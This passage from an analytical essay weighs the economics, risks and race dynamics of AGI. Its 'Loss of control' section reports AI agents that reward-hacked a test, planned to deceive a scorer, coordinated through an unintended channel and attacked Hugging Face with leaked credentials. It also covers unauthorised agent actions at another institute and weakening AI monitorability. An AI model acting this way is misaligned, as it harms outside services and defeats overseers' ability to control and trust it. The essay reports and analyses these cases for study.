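A small example shows how weak links work. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, every task is essential, and more of one is a poor substitute for less of another. Suppose there are two tasks, such as analysing data and running experiments, with amounts A and B. If substitution between them is about as hard as Korinek and colleagues assume, output is

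1 / (1/A + 1/B)

With two units each of analysis and experiments, output is 1. If AI makes analysis unlimited, output rises only to 2, because the number of experiments limits it. Analysts could retrain to run experiments, which would help, but experiments would still limit output.

Jones and Tonetti fitted a full model to American data since 1950. In their model, if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to improve as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks holding back output. The historical data are less reliable than they look, because they asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks had become automated in each year.

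*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a very different result. In its model, better technology speeds up research in other fields, and higher output pays for more research. If AI fully automates software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, growth becomes explosive within six years in one simple simulation. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough.

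Anton Korinek co-wrote both this paper and the Anthropic scenarios, in which faster research adds very little by 2030 because it still depends on physical work. The two results are compatible because the Anthropic model leaves out some of the feedback that drives explosive growth. An economist can therefore take the possibility of explosive growth seriously without expecting it this decade.

Moll and Imas hold roughly that view. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing dramatically but consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Growth that fast would require, among other things, rapid automation of the whole economy, buyers for all the extra output, and consumers who did not shift their spending to things that still need people or scarce materials. They think 4 to 5 per cent is more reasonable, which would double the economy in about 15 years. Their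 estimate seems the most sensible of these because it allows for both very capable AI and slow physical work. Laboratories, power stations and clinical trials would still be weak links after AGI had removed the intellectual ones.

### Who would receive the gains

Faster growth would not necessarily make most people richer. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, the US economy is 32 per cent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, but labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Workers would then earn about 1 per cent less in total than they would without AI, assuming their share would otherwise have stayed at 60 per cent. Owners of capital would earn about 80 per cent more. Wages in office and professional jobs would be 11.5 per cent lower than without AI, and wages in other jobs would be 34 per cent higher.

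The Tribune reports that labour's share of business output had already fallen to 53 per cent by the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. (The official series measures this share differently from Korinek and colleagues.) The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* calculates that total wages rose only 0.6 per cent after inflation over the previous year, and suggests that richer households were spending their stock market gains. These figures don't prove that AI caused the decline, but they show that wages can fail to keep pace with economic growth.

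Abundance would still be possible in this scenario, but it would depend on political decisions that no AI company can promise, such as taxing the winners and sharing the proceeds. Acemoglu is pessimistic about those decisions. The Logic quotes him as saying that if developers did achieve AGI, it would mean "goodbye to shared prosperity".

### Benefits without AGI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University see AI as a "normal technology", which changes society profoundly but gradually, as electricity did. On this view, most of the benefit comes from people finding good uses for AI and reorganising their work around it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He adds that the framework holds unless and until something like recursive self-improvement breaks the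 pattern. Amodei says recursive self-improvement has begun, so Narayanan's view is less secure than it was, though faster progress in the laboratory would not by itself make hospitals or factories change faster.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who wrote Keep the Future Human, wants powerful AI but not AGI. He thinks the danger comes from combining great ability, autonomy and generality in one system. AlphaFold is highly capable, but it does only one kind of work and does not pursue its own goals. Developers could build similar tools to design materials or screen drugs, and leave people to decide what to do with the results. In a more modest example, Acemoglu's research group is building a tool that identifies what pupils have not understood and suggests how a teacher might group them. The tool needs only a medium-sized language model.

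The main difficulty is keeping tools from turning into agents. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre describes how competition pushes people to hand over decisions to AI. A chief executive whose rivals let AI act on its own will be tempted to do the same, and companies that sell AI tools will be tempted to sell agents instead. The law would therefore probably need to limit how autonomous and general tool AI can be.

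Supporters of AGI can also reply that narrow tools will not solve the hardest problems. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers calculate very quickly but people still decide which hypothesis to test. If that choice holds science back, the remedy is a system that can form hypotheses across several fields, plan experiments and learn from the results, which is close to a description of AGI. Ageing, for example, involves so many connected processes that a set of narrow tools might never be enough. The recent mathematical results also came from the companies racing to build AGI.

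This reply is strongest for problems where ideas are scarce, but in medicine good ideas already wait years for trials. We also don't know how much of the work needs AGI, since the systems that resolved Navier–Stokes fall short of it. Nobody can yet rule out that treating ageing or the worst cancers will need AGI, but the large benefits AI can bring without it are much better established.

### Spending computing power on people

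In the autumn of 2026 this disagreement turned to how AI companies should use their chips. Mark Zuckerberg argued that using most computing power to serve people, instead of racing towards AI self-improvement, was one of the surest ways to stay safe, and Meta pledged to do so. In Townhall, Thayer proposes that every frontier company commit at least 75 per cent of its computing power to serving people. He cites an estimate that these companies now use less than 40 per cent to run models for users, and complains that they have promised an end to disease for years without naming a disease that AI has cured.

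The proposal would slow the race, but perhaps not for long. If a company cut the share of its computing power used to develop new models from 60 to 25 per cent, while its total computing power doubled each year, it would have as much for development as before after about 15 months. Companies would also need to agree on what counts as serving people, since a customer can use a model to do AI research. Meta gives up less under the pledge than the leaders would, because it is behind them and makes its money from consumer services.

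Thayer also wants the government to direct AI at curing cancer before Trump's term ends in January 2029, which he calls "very doable". He suggests that computing power rather than ideas may now limit medical discovery. But the time needed for clinical trials seems to be the limit, since even rentosertib, which is already in Phase III, will have results too late for that deadline.

### What uncertainty does to the case for haste

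Bostrom's calculations show how much harm delay would do if AGI brought much longer lives. If AGI has only an even chance of providing cures that ordinary AI would not, the expected number of deaths from a year's delay is half what it would be if AGI were certain to provide them. Even if every cure takes seven years to test, building AGI a year later would still delay each cure by a year. The delay would do less harm only if something other than AGI were the bottleneck, for instance if there were already more promising drugs than hospitals could test.

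Uncertainty also makes it more valuable to wait and learn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benefits of AGI are equally likely to be worth 100 or 10, and that its dangers would do harm equal to 40. Building it now has an expected value of 55 minus 40, or 15. Someone who could first find out how large the benefits were would build only if they were worth 100, for an expected value of 30. Waiting is therefore better if the delay itself loses less than 15. The next few years should provide some of this information, as trials of drugs from AI companies finish and productivity figures show whether firms are learning to use the models they have.

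Waiting also looks better because the harms may come before the benefits. Jones notes that weak links slow progress but can speed up damage. Developing a cure requires every step to work, whereas an attacker who uses AI to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory may need only one weak point.

The argument for waiting is much weaker for people who are already seriously ill. A patient with scarred lungs may not live until 2029, and for that patient the harm of waiting could easily outweigh the benefit of anything learned in the meantime. But medicines from an AGI built next year would also have to go through trials. Quicker trials and earlier access to experimental drugs, neither of which requires AGI, might help such patients sooner.

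## How large the risks are

Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on how much harm it could prevent. More than 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, reviewed the evidence in the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which makes no policy recommendations (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*). The report's main warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities (Fattahi, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Much of the best evidence, especially on loss of control, has appeared since then.

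### Loss of control

Developers train models partly by giving them tasks and rewarding high scores. Paul Christiano, who co-invented one of the training methods behind ChatGPT and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, thinks this produces models that pursue high scores and will increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Christiano (2026) says in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

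In July 2026, OpenAI's agents cheated on a scale nobody had seen before. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found they could leave messages for each other in the system they used to install software. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days.

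Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way, so they set out to deceive it. OpenAI was running no such check. One agent sent the others hundreds of assignments, and some agents ruined their own chances of passing to run experiments for the group.

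On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face, which might reveal how the scorer worked. The next day they got their own code running on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack, although they wrote in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task.

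The damage was small. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials, and it found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the agents also attacked one other outside service. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face cut the agents off.

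The incident is strong evidence that current alignment methods are unreliable. The agents understood their instructions and knew they were going beyond them. The incident also shows that a fairly ordinary fault, caring too much about a score, can lead to a serious attack when hundreds of agents cooperate.

The attack is much weaker evidence that AI systems want power. In the cases METR saw, agents that planned to falsify their records were trying to fool the scorer, not people. Christiano argues that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control. Those exceptions are large, and the conditions were also unusual, because the test itself called for hacking and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. METR did not investigate how the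 behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is a guess about capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. But similar, less severe incidents have happened at other companies, and one happened at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute's *Incident Report* describes how agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a single test. Staff contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. One company's carelessness is not enough to explain incidents at so many organisations.

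As long as alignment is unreliable, safety depends on catching bad behaviour. Developers often have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. On 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the AI Security Institute had expected. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what that reasoning shows when asked. METR could explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face largely because it could read what they had written, and investigators of a similar attack in a few years may have much less to read.

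### Misuse

AI lets less skilled hackers find weaknesses faster and attack more targets at once. The International AI Safety Report found that AI agents had reached the top 5 per cent in cybersecurity competitions. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the AI Security Institute had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, which is more than fivefold growth a year.

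Real attacks have increased too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack that forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). "AI-assisted" can mean anything from a better-written email to an attack that runs by itself, so the count is weak evidence of how much difference AI made.

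More worryingly, unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects data, according to ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and said there was no immediate threat to the public. This case ended well because the developers found the weaknesses before an attacker did. If a similar model's weights had been stolen or published, defenders might have had no warning.

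Biological weapons could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, but the evidence is thinner. The International AI Safety Report found that 23 per cent of high-performing biological AI tools had the potential for misuse. These tools could help an attacker, who would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. The absence of an attack so far is only slightly reassuring, because very few people have tried and a single success could start a pandemic.

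### Concentration of power

Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do their jobs, a small group might be able to seize or keep power without them. Better alignment would make this danger worse, because the group could rely on its systems to obey.

There is little direct evidence of how likely AI is to make countries authoritarian, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel's forecasts from May and June 2026. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, currently count as authoritarian. If AI progresses rapidly by 2030, the median expert sees a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least two of the other eight will join them by 2040. Without that assumption, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian countries in the group to stay about the same. The most pessimistic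 forecasters argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

Secrecy adds to the danger. Inc. Russia reports a warning from the AI Security Institute that companies may never release some of the models they now keep in-house for months. The encryption weaknesses are an example of the danger, because for a time two companies knew about these gaps in the world's security and governments did not.

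### Jobs and financial stability

Social disruption is already visible, though it is still mild. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that overall employment may not fall, but says demand for entry-level workers in creative professions is declining. That decline could do lasting harm even if total employment holds up, because people usually become experts by doing junior work. The International AI Safety Report also cites early findings that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking.

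The race also creates a financial risk, whether or not anyone reaches AGI. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and these qualities make trouble in one place more likely to spread. If the expected profits do not arrive, many people who never chose to invest in AI will share the losses.

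A recession or a bad decade for young workers is far more likely than extinction, though it would be far less terrible. Countries have recovered from both before, but they might not recover if AI permanently took over most work and its owners kept the proceeds.

### What experts and forecasters estimate

The panel gave very different forecasts for a large accident and a global catastrophe. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, put it at 70 per cent, and the general public at 35 per cent. Most forecasters expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

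The most widely quoted figure for the risk of extinction comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Some of them estimated how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. People arriving at a public event at Harvard answered almost the same question, and their median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent.

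In a forecasting tournament discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause extinction at 0.4 per cent, while specialists put it at 3 per cent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models answered the 2023 question. The table compares the results.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
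|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.4% |
| Specialists in the tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Expert panel in 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel in 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 10% |
| 1,321 AI researchers in 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
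| Harvard audience before the event | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 40–60% |
| 241 AI models in 2026 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% |

Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures of 10 to 25 per cent for Amodei, 20 per cent for Bengio, above 95 per cent for Yudkowsky and 99.9 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They differ partly because people are answering different questions. Many estimates set no time limit, and "doom" can mean that everyone dies or that people survive without control over their future. The panel's estimate is five times as high if AI advances rapidly.

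The choice of respondents matters at least as much. Someone who goes to a talk on extinction is probably worried about it already. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports complaints that the 2023 survey's framing encouraged alarming answers and that its backers belonged to a movement preoccupied with existential threats. The objection to the framing has some force, because people who would never have mentioned extinction may feel they should give it at least a few per cent once asked, although the survey did let them answer zero.

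The AI models agreed far more closely than the experts did, with 90 per cent of the models giving estimates between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Their agreement adds almost no evidence, because the models learned from much the same text, including the experts' own estimates.

### What one number can mean

Nobody can calculate the risk from AGI by counting past cases, because there are none. A probability of 5 per cent is therefore a measure of someone's confidence. The person considers a catastrophe about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of 20. Such an estimate can still be unreasonable, for example if it conflicts with the person's other beliefs or doesn't change when new evidence arrives.

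These forecasts are almost impossible to check, though. Suppose you think the superforecasters' 0.4 per cent and the specialists' 3 per cent are equally likely to be right, and humanity survives to 2100. Survival was only slightly more likely if the superforecasters were right, so your confidence in them should rise only from 50 per cent to 50.7. The main alternative is to see how well the same people predict nearer events, but a good record on elections or wars may not carry over to a technology with no precedent.

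Amodei's objection to treating the risk as fixed also applies to single-number estimates. Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* quotes him as saying that a 10 per cent chance "sounds like it's a roll of the dice", even though the industry could still take a path on which disaster is very unlikely.

Suppose, for example, that the risk is 2 per cent if companies develop AI carefully and 30 per cent if they rush. Someone who thinks there is a 29 per cent chance of a rush will estimate the overall risk at about 10 per cent. That figure is an average of the two cases, and a government that could prevent the rush would cut the risk to 2 per cent. Christiano's estimate also depends on how people develop AI. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50 per cent if they build it as fast and as easily as they can, and hopes that they will do better.

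The average is still useful, although Amodei's objection is right. No single company chooses the path, and most people have no say in it. For them, the risk includes the chance that the industry will take the wrong path.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can point out that every incident so far has ended with little harm. The agents in the Hugging Face attack, for example, never found the general way to fool the scorer that they were looking for. In *P(doom)*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) accepts most of Amodei's observations but opposes his conclusions. He writes that today's systems can be annoying but that people can turn them off once they find them. He does not think the world is close to an agent that would break into computing centres and copy itself there to survive. He worries more about what AI does to everyone who does not work at an AI company.

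Sceptics also distrust the people who raise the alarm, because the leading companies can profit from both dramatic warnings and strict rules. Even Amodei concedes part of this, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent and called for extreme measures without evidence to justify them.

Forecasters with no commercial stake in AI tend to expect slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2050 as the median expert's date for AGI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings.

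These are good reasons to doubt claims of near-certain doom, but each has a weakness. The Hugging Face attack stopped because the victim cut off access and many of the agents' runs had ended. OpenAI learned of it days later. Ronacher himself notes that companies seem able to lose track of what their systems are doing, and they cannot turn off a system they have not noticed. Some of the evidence comes from organizations with less to gain. METR took no payment for its investigation, although it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, and the AI Security Institute is part of a government.

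In 2025, the panel's median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about a 6 per cent chance in the first year, which is when AI did it. This suggests taking the panel's forecasts for rapid progress more seriously than those for slow progress, though one surprise does not discredit the panel.

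### Whether self-improvement will run away

The sceptics' most important argument is that recursive self-improvement may not make progress accelerate, because each advance may be harder to find than the last. This matters because the largest risks depend on AI advancing faster than people can respond. Suppose each generation of models makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each new generation takes twice as much research as the last, the waits between generations will grow longer, even though AI is improving itself. If each takes only 1.2 times as much, each wait will be a fifth shorter than the one before, and progress will keep accelerating until something else limits it. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

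Several tests in 2026 supported the sceptics. Epoch AI asked two leading models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally studied those questions rejected both results.

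Figures from inside the companies suggest the opposite. The AI Security Institute summarised them in a letter to Burnham on 30 November, according to Inc. Russia. In August, Claude did most of the work on 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work each day, up from half a day at the start of the year.

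Neither figure shows that research has become six times as fast. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). The effect may be larger, because AI also helps substantially with more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's research work. But the companies produced these numbers themselves, and neither company has reported an AI that develops its successor alone. The institute adds that progress could slow if developers run short of computing power or new training data, or if models remain poor at interpreting ambiguous results.

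The evidence suggests that AI is now very good at carrying out research but much worse at deciding what to research and judging the results. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* also says that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. A runaway within months therefore looks unlikely, though the jump from 1 to 26 per cent in half a year is a reason not to rely on that conclusion.

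Self-improvement could also be dangerous without accelerating out of control. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems do the checking, and any faults those systems miss may carry over into the next generation of models. The institute told Burnham that it was highly uncertain how fast capabilities would grow. It was more definite about companies' current safety techniques, saying there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

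## Whether competition makes racing rational: the game theory

People who accept that AGI is dangerous often say they must race because their rivals will build it anyway. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show what someone has to believe for this argument to hold.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

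| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does (4 instead of 3 if B holds back, 2 instead of nothing if B races), and the same is true for B. So both race, and each gets 2 when each could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one facing the two companies that skipped their safety tests. A promise to hold back does not solve it, because each country would gain by breaking the promise.

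The two philosophers then change the payoffs. They lower the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1, because a race is so dangerous. Racing remains just as tempting, since a country that holds back alone still gets nothing. Two other changes remove the temptation to race when the other country holds back. They cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring dominance, and raise the payoff when both hold back from 3 to 5, because cooperation could reduce many of the risks.

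| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A races | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Now A does best by copying B. Both holding back and both racing are therefore Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither side gains by changing course alone. A game with two such outcomes, one better for everybody, is a coordination game, also known as a trust dilemma or stag hunt. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own, but a hunter who waits for the stag alone goes hungry.

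The result depends on the numbers. For someone who thinks racing alone is worth 6, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. The tables show that the two sides disagree about whether a country would still want to race if it knew its rival would not.

### What makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, assumed a race and asked how careful the teams would be. In their model, each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first AI. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Enmity measures how much the teams mind losing. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

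The table shows the risk of disaster under their formulas when skill can vary by twice as much as a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

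More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely, as one would expect. More surprisingly, so does teams' knowledge of their own and each other's skill. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay in front. When everyone's skill is public and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to the maximum of 1, so a lead of 0.3 means a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

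This gives some support to Amodei's hope that a longer American lead would leave "breathing room" for safety. It also suggests that the present race, in which the top companies are months apart and publish their test scores, has one of the more dangerous structures.

Adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters far more than cutting corners, because the winner among many teams is then likely to be both skilled and careful. For example, if the range of skill is ten times what a team gains by dropping its precautions, and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent.

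In this model, somebody always builds the AI, so the model cannot show whether the teams might agree to stop. Two papers from May 2026 address that question and seem to contradict each other.

### A danger that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that greater danger does not deter racers at all. Two players can each deploy AGI first. Let V be the value of the prize, π the chance that the AGI is safe, D the harm a catastrophe would do to each player, and I the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

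leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

A catastrophe hurts the follower as much as the leader, so the same term appears in both lines and cancels out when a player compares them. Leading beats following whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose that deploying costs 1 unit and carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would do each player 20 units of harm. Leading is then better than following if the prize is worth more than about 1.2, but the leader expects a net gain only if it is worth more than 4.7. Between those values, the players deploy even though each expects to lose by it. Tan calls this range the suicide region. If the harm doubles to 40, the lower limit stays at 1.2 but the upper limit rises to 8.2, so a worse catastrophe makes the suicide region larger.

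A nuclear standoff is different because a country that does not fire survives as long as its enemy does not fire either. The worse the war would be, the less attractive it is to strike first. In Tan's AGI race, waiting gives no protection, because the rival deploys instead.

Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. The training delays at OpenAI and Anthropic after the incidents of summer 2026 are only weak evidence against this, since they were partial and may have had other causes.

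### A danger that makes stopping rational

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach almost the opposite conclusion. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. A state that pauses gives up speed for safety, but it may still win, and if it does, it keeps control. Let C be the harm from losing control, measured against the benefit of winning safely. Depending on C and on how far one state is ahead, the states find themselves in one of four "worlds":

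- Safe Harmony, in which both pause because racing is too dangerous;
- Preemption, in which both race because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe;
- Trust, in which each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race;
- Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

If two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, the model's formulas place them in Preemption when C is below 1.6, in Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony when it is above 8.9. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the benefit, the boundaries fall to 0.8 and 5.9. If the winner takes all but the uncertainty is twice as great, they fall to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then does less to help a state win.

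Many Americans fear subversion, in which a reckless laggard overtakes a careful leader. If the leader is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time when both states make the same choice, subversion occurs when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Above that range, the laggard also prefers to pause.

Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 per cent figure by judgement rather than taking it from a survey. They set it above the usual median forecast for extinction because between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers in one survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster comparable to extinction. Their assumption that a state which pauses runs no risk is more generous to pausing, making it look better than it probably is. Two of the paper's authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

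### Why both results can be right

An invented example shows how the two results fit together. Two countries compete for a prize worth 1, and each has an even chance of winning it if both race or both pause. If only one races, it wins the prize unless there is a catastrophe. If either or both race, there is a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe, which would destroy the prize and leave each country with a loss of C.

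| Your choice | If the rival races | If the rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.85 − 0.15C |
| Pause | −0.15C | 0.5 |

If the rival races, racing is better than pausing by 0.425 for any value of C, which is Tan's result. If the rival pauses, pausing is better once C exceeds about 2.3, which puts the countries in the world of Trust. Tan's conclusion follows from his assumptions that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if you don't. A player in Tan's suicide region expects to lose by deploying, so it would prefer that nobody deploy.

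Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, get both results from a single model. Two countries develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace, and both suffer a harm c if either accelerates. Let A and B be the values of coming first and second, and x the chance that a country at the normal pace beats one that accelerates. If the rival accelerates, c makes no difference to the choice. If the rival does not, accelerating pays only when

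c < (0.5 − x)(A − B)

Above that limit, the prisoner's dilemma turns into a coordination game. If coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and the slower country has a 30 per cent chance of winning, the limit is 16.

Even if a rival is certain to race, the danger matters if joining in makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose that in the invented example a second racer raises the risk from 15 to 30 per cent. Joining the race is then worth 0.35 − 0.3C, and pausing alone is better if C exceeds 2.3. If the second racer adds only one percentage point, pausing alone is better only if C exceeds 42.

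Anyone who says racing makes no difference because the rival will build AGI anyway must believe that a second racer adds almost nothing to the risk. Armstrong and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, because in their model adding a competitor usually makes everyone less careful.

### How much trust is enough

Governments are rarely certain what a rival will do, and their uncertainty gives the danger a way back into the decision. In the invented example with a fixed risk of 15 per cent, a country does better to pause if the chance that its rival will pause is higher than

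0.425/(0.15C + 0.075)

When C is 3, the country needs to be 81 per cent confident that its rival won't race. When C is 10, it needs only 27 per cent, and when C is 100, about 3 per cent. Greater danger therefore deters every country except one that is convinced its rival will race.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superpowers need relatively little trust in each other to refrain from racing. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Even then, in their view, a state could win only if it escaped an attack by its rival, kept control of the system and stopped the few people in charge from seizing power at home.

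In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is greater than one in nine. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final numbers, the threshold is one in three. These figures are illustrations too, but they support Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspections do not need to be perfect.

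*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how high the risk of catastrophe must be for an agreement to be stable. The risk must exceed 50 per cent if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more. Someone who puts the risk at exactly 10 per cent can call the race a prisoner's dilemma only if they believe a catastrophe would be less than nine times as bad as winning would be good.

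This threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose, because it concerns a country's temptation to race when its rival has paused. But the worse a defeat would be, the more a country must trust its rival before it risks pausing.

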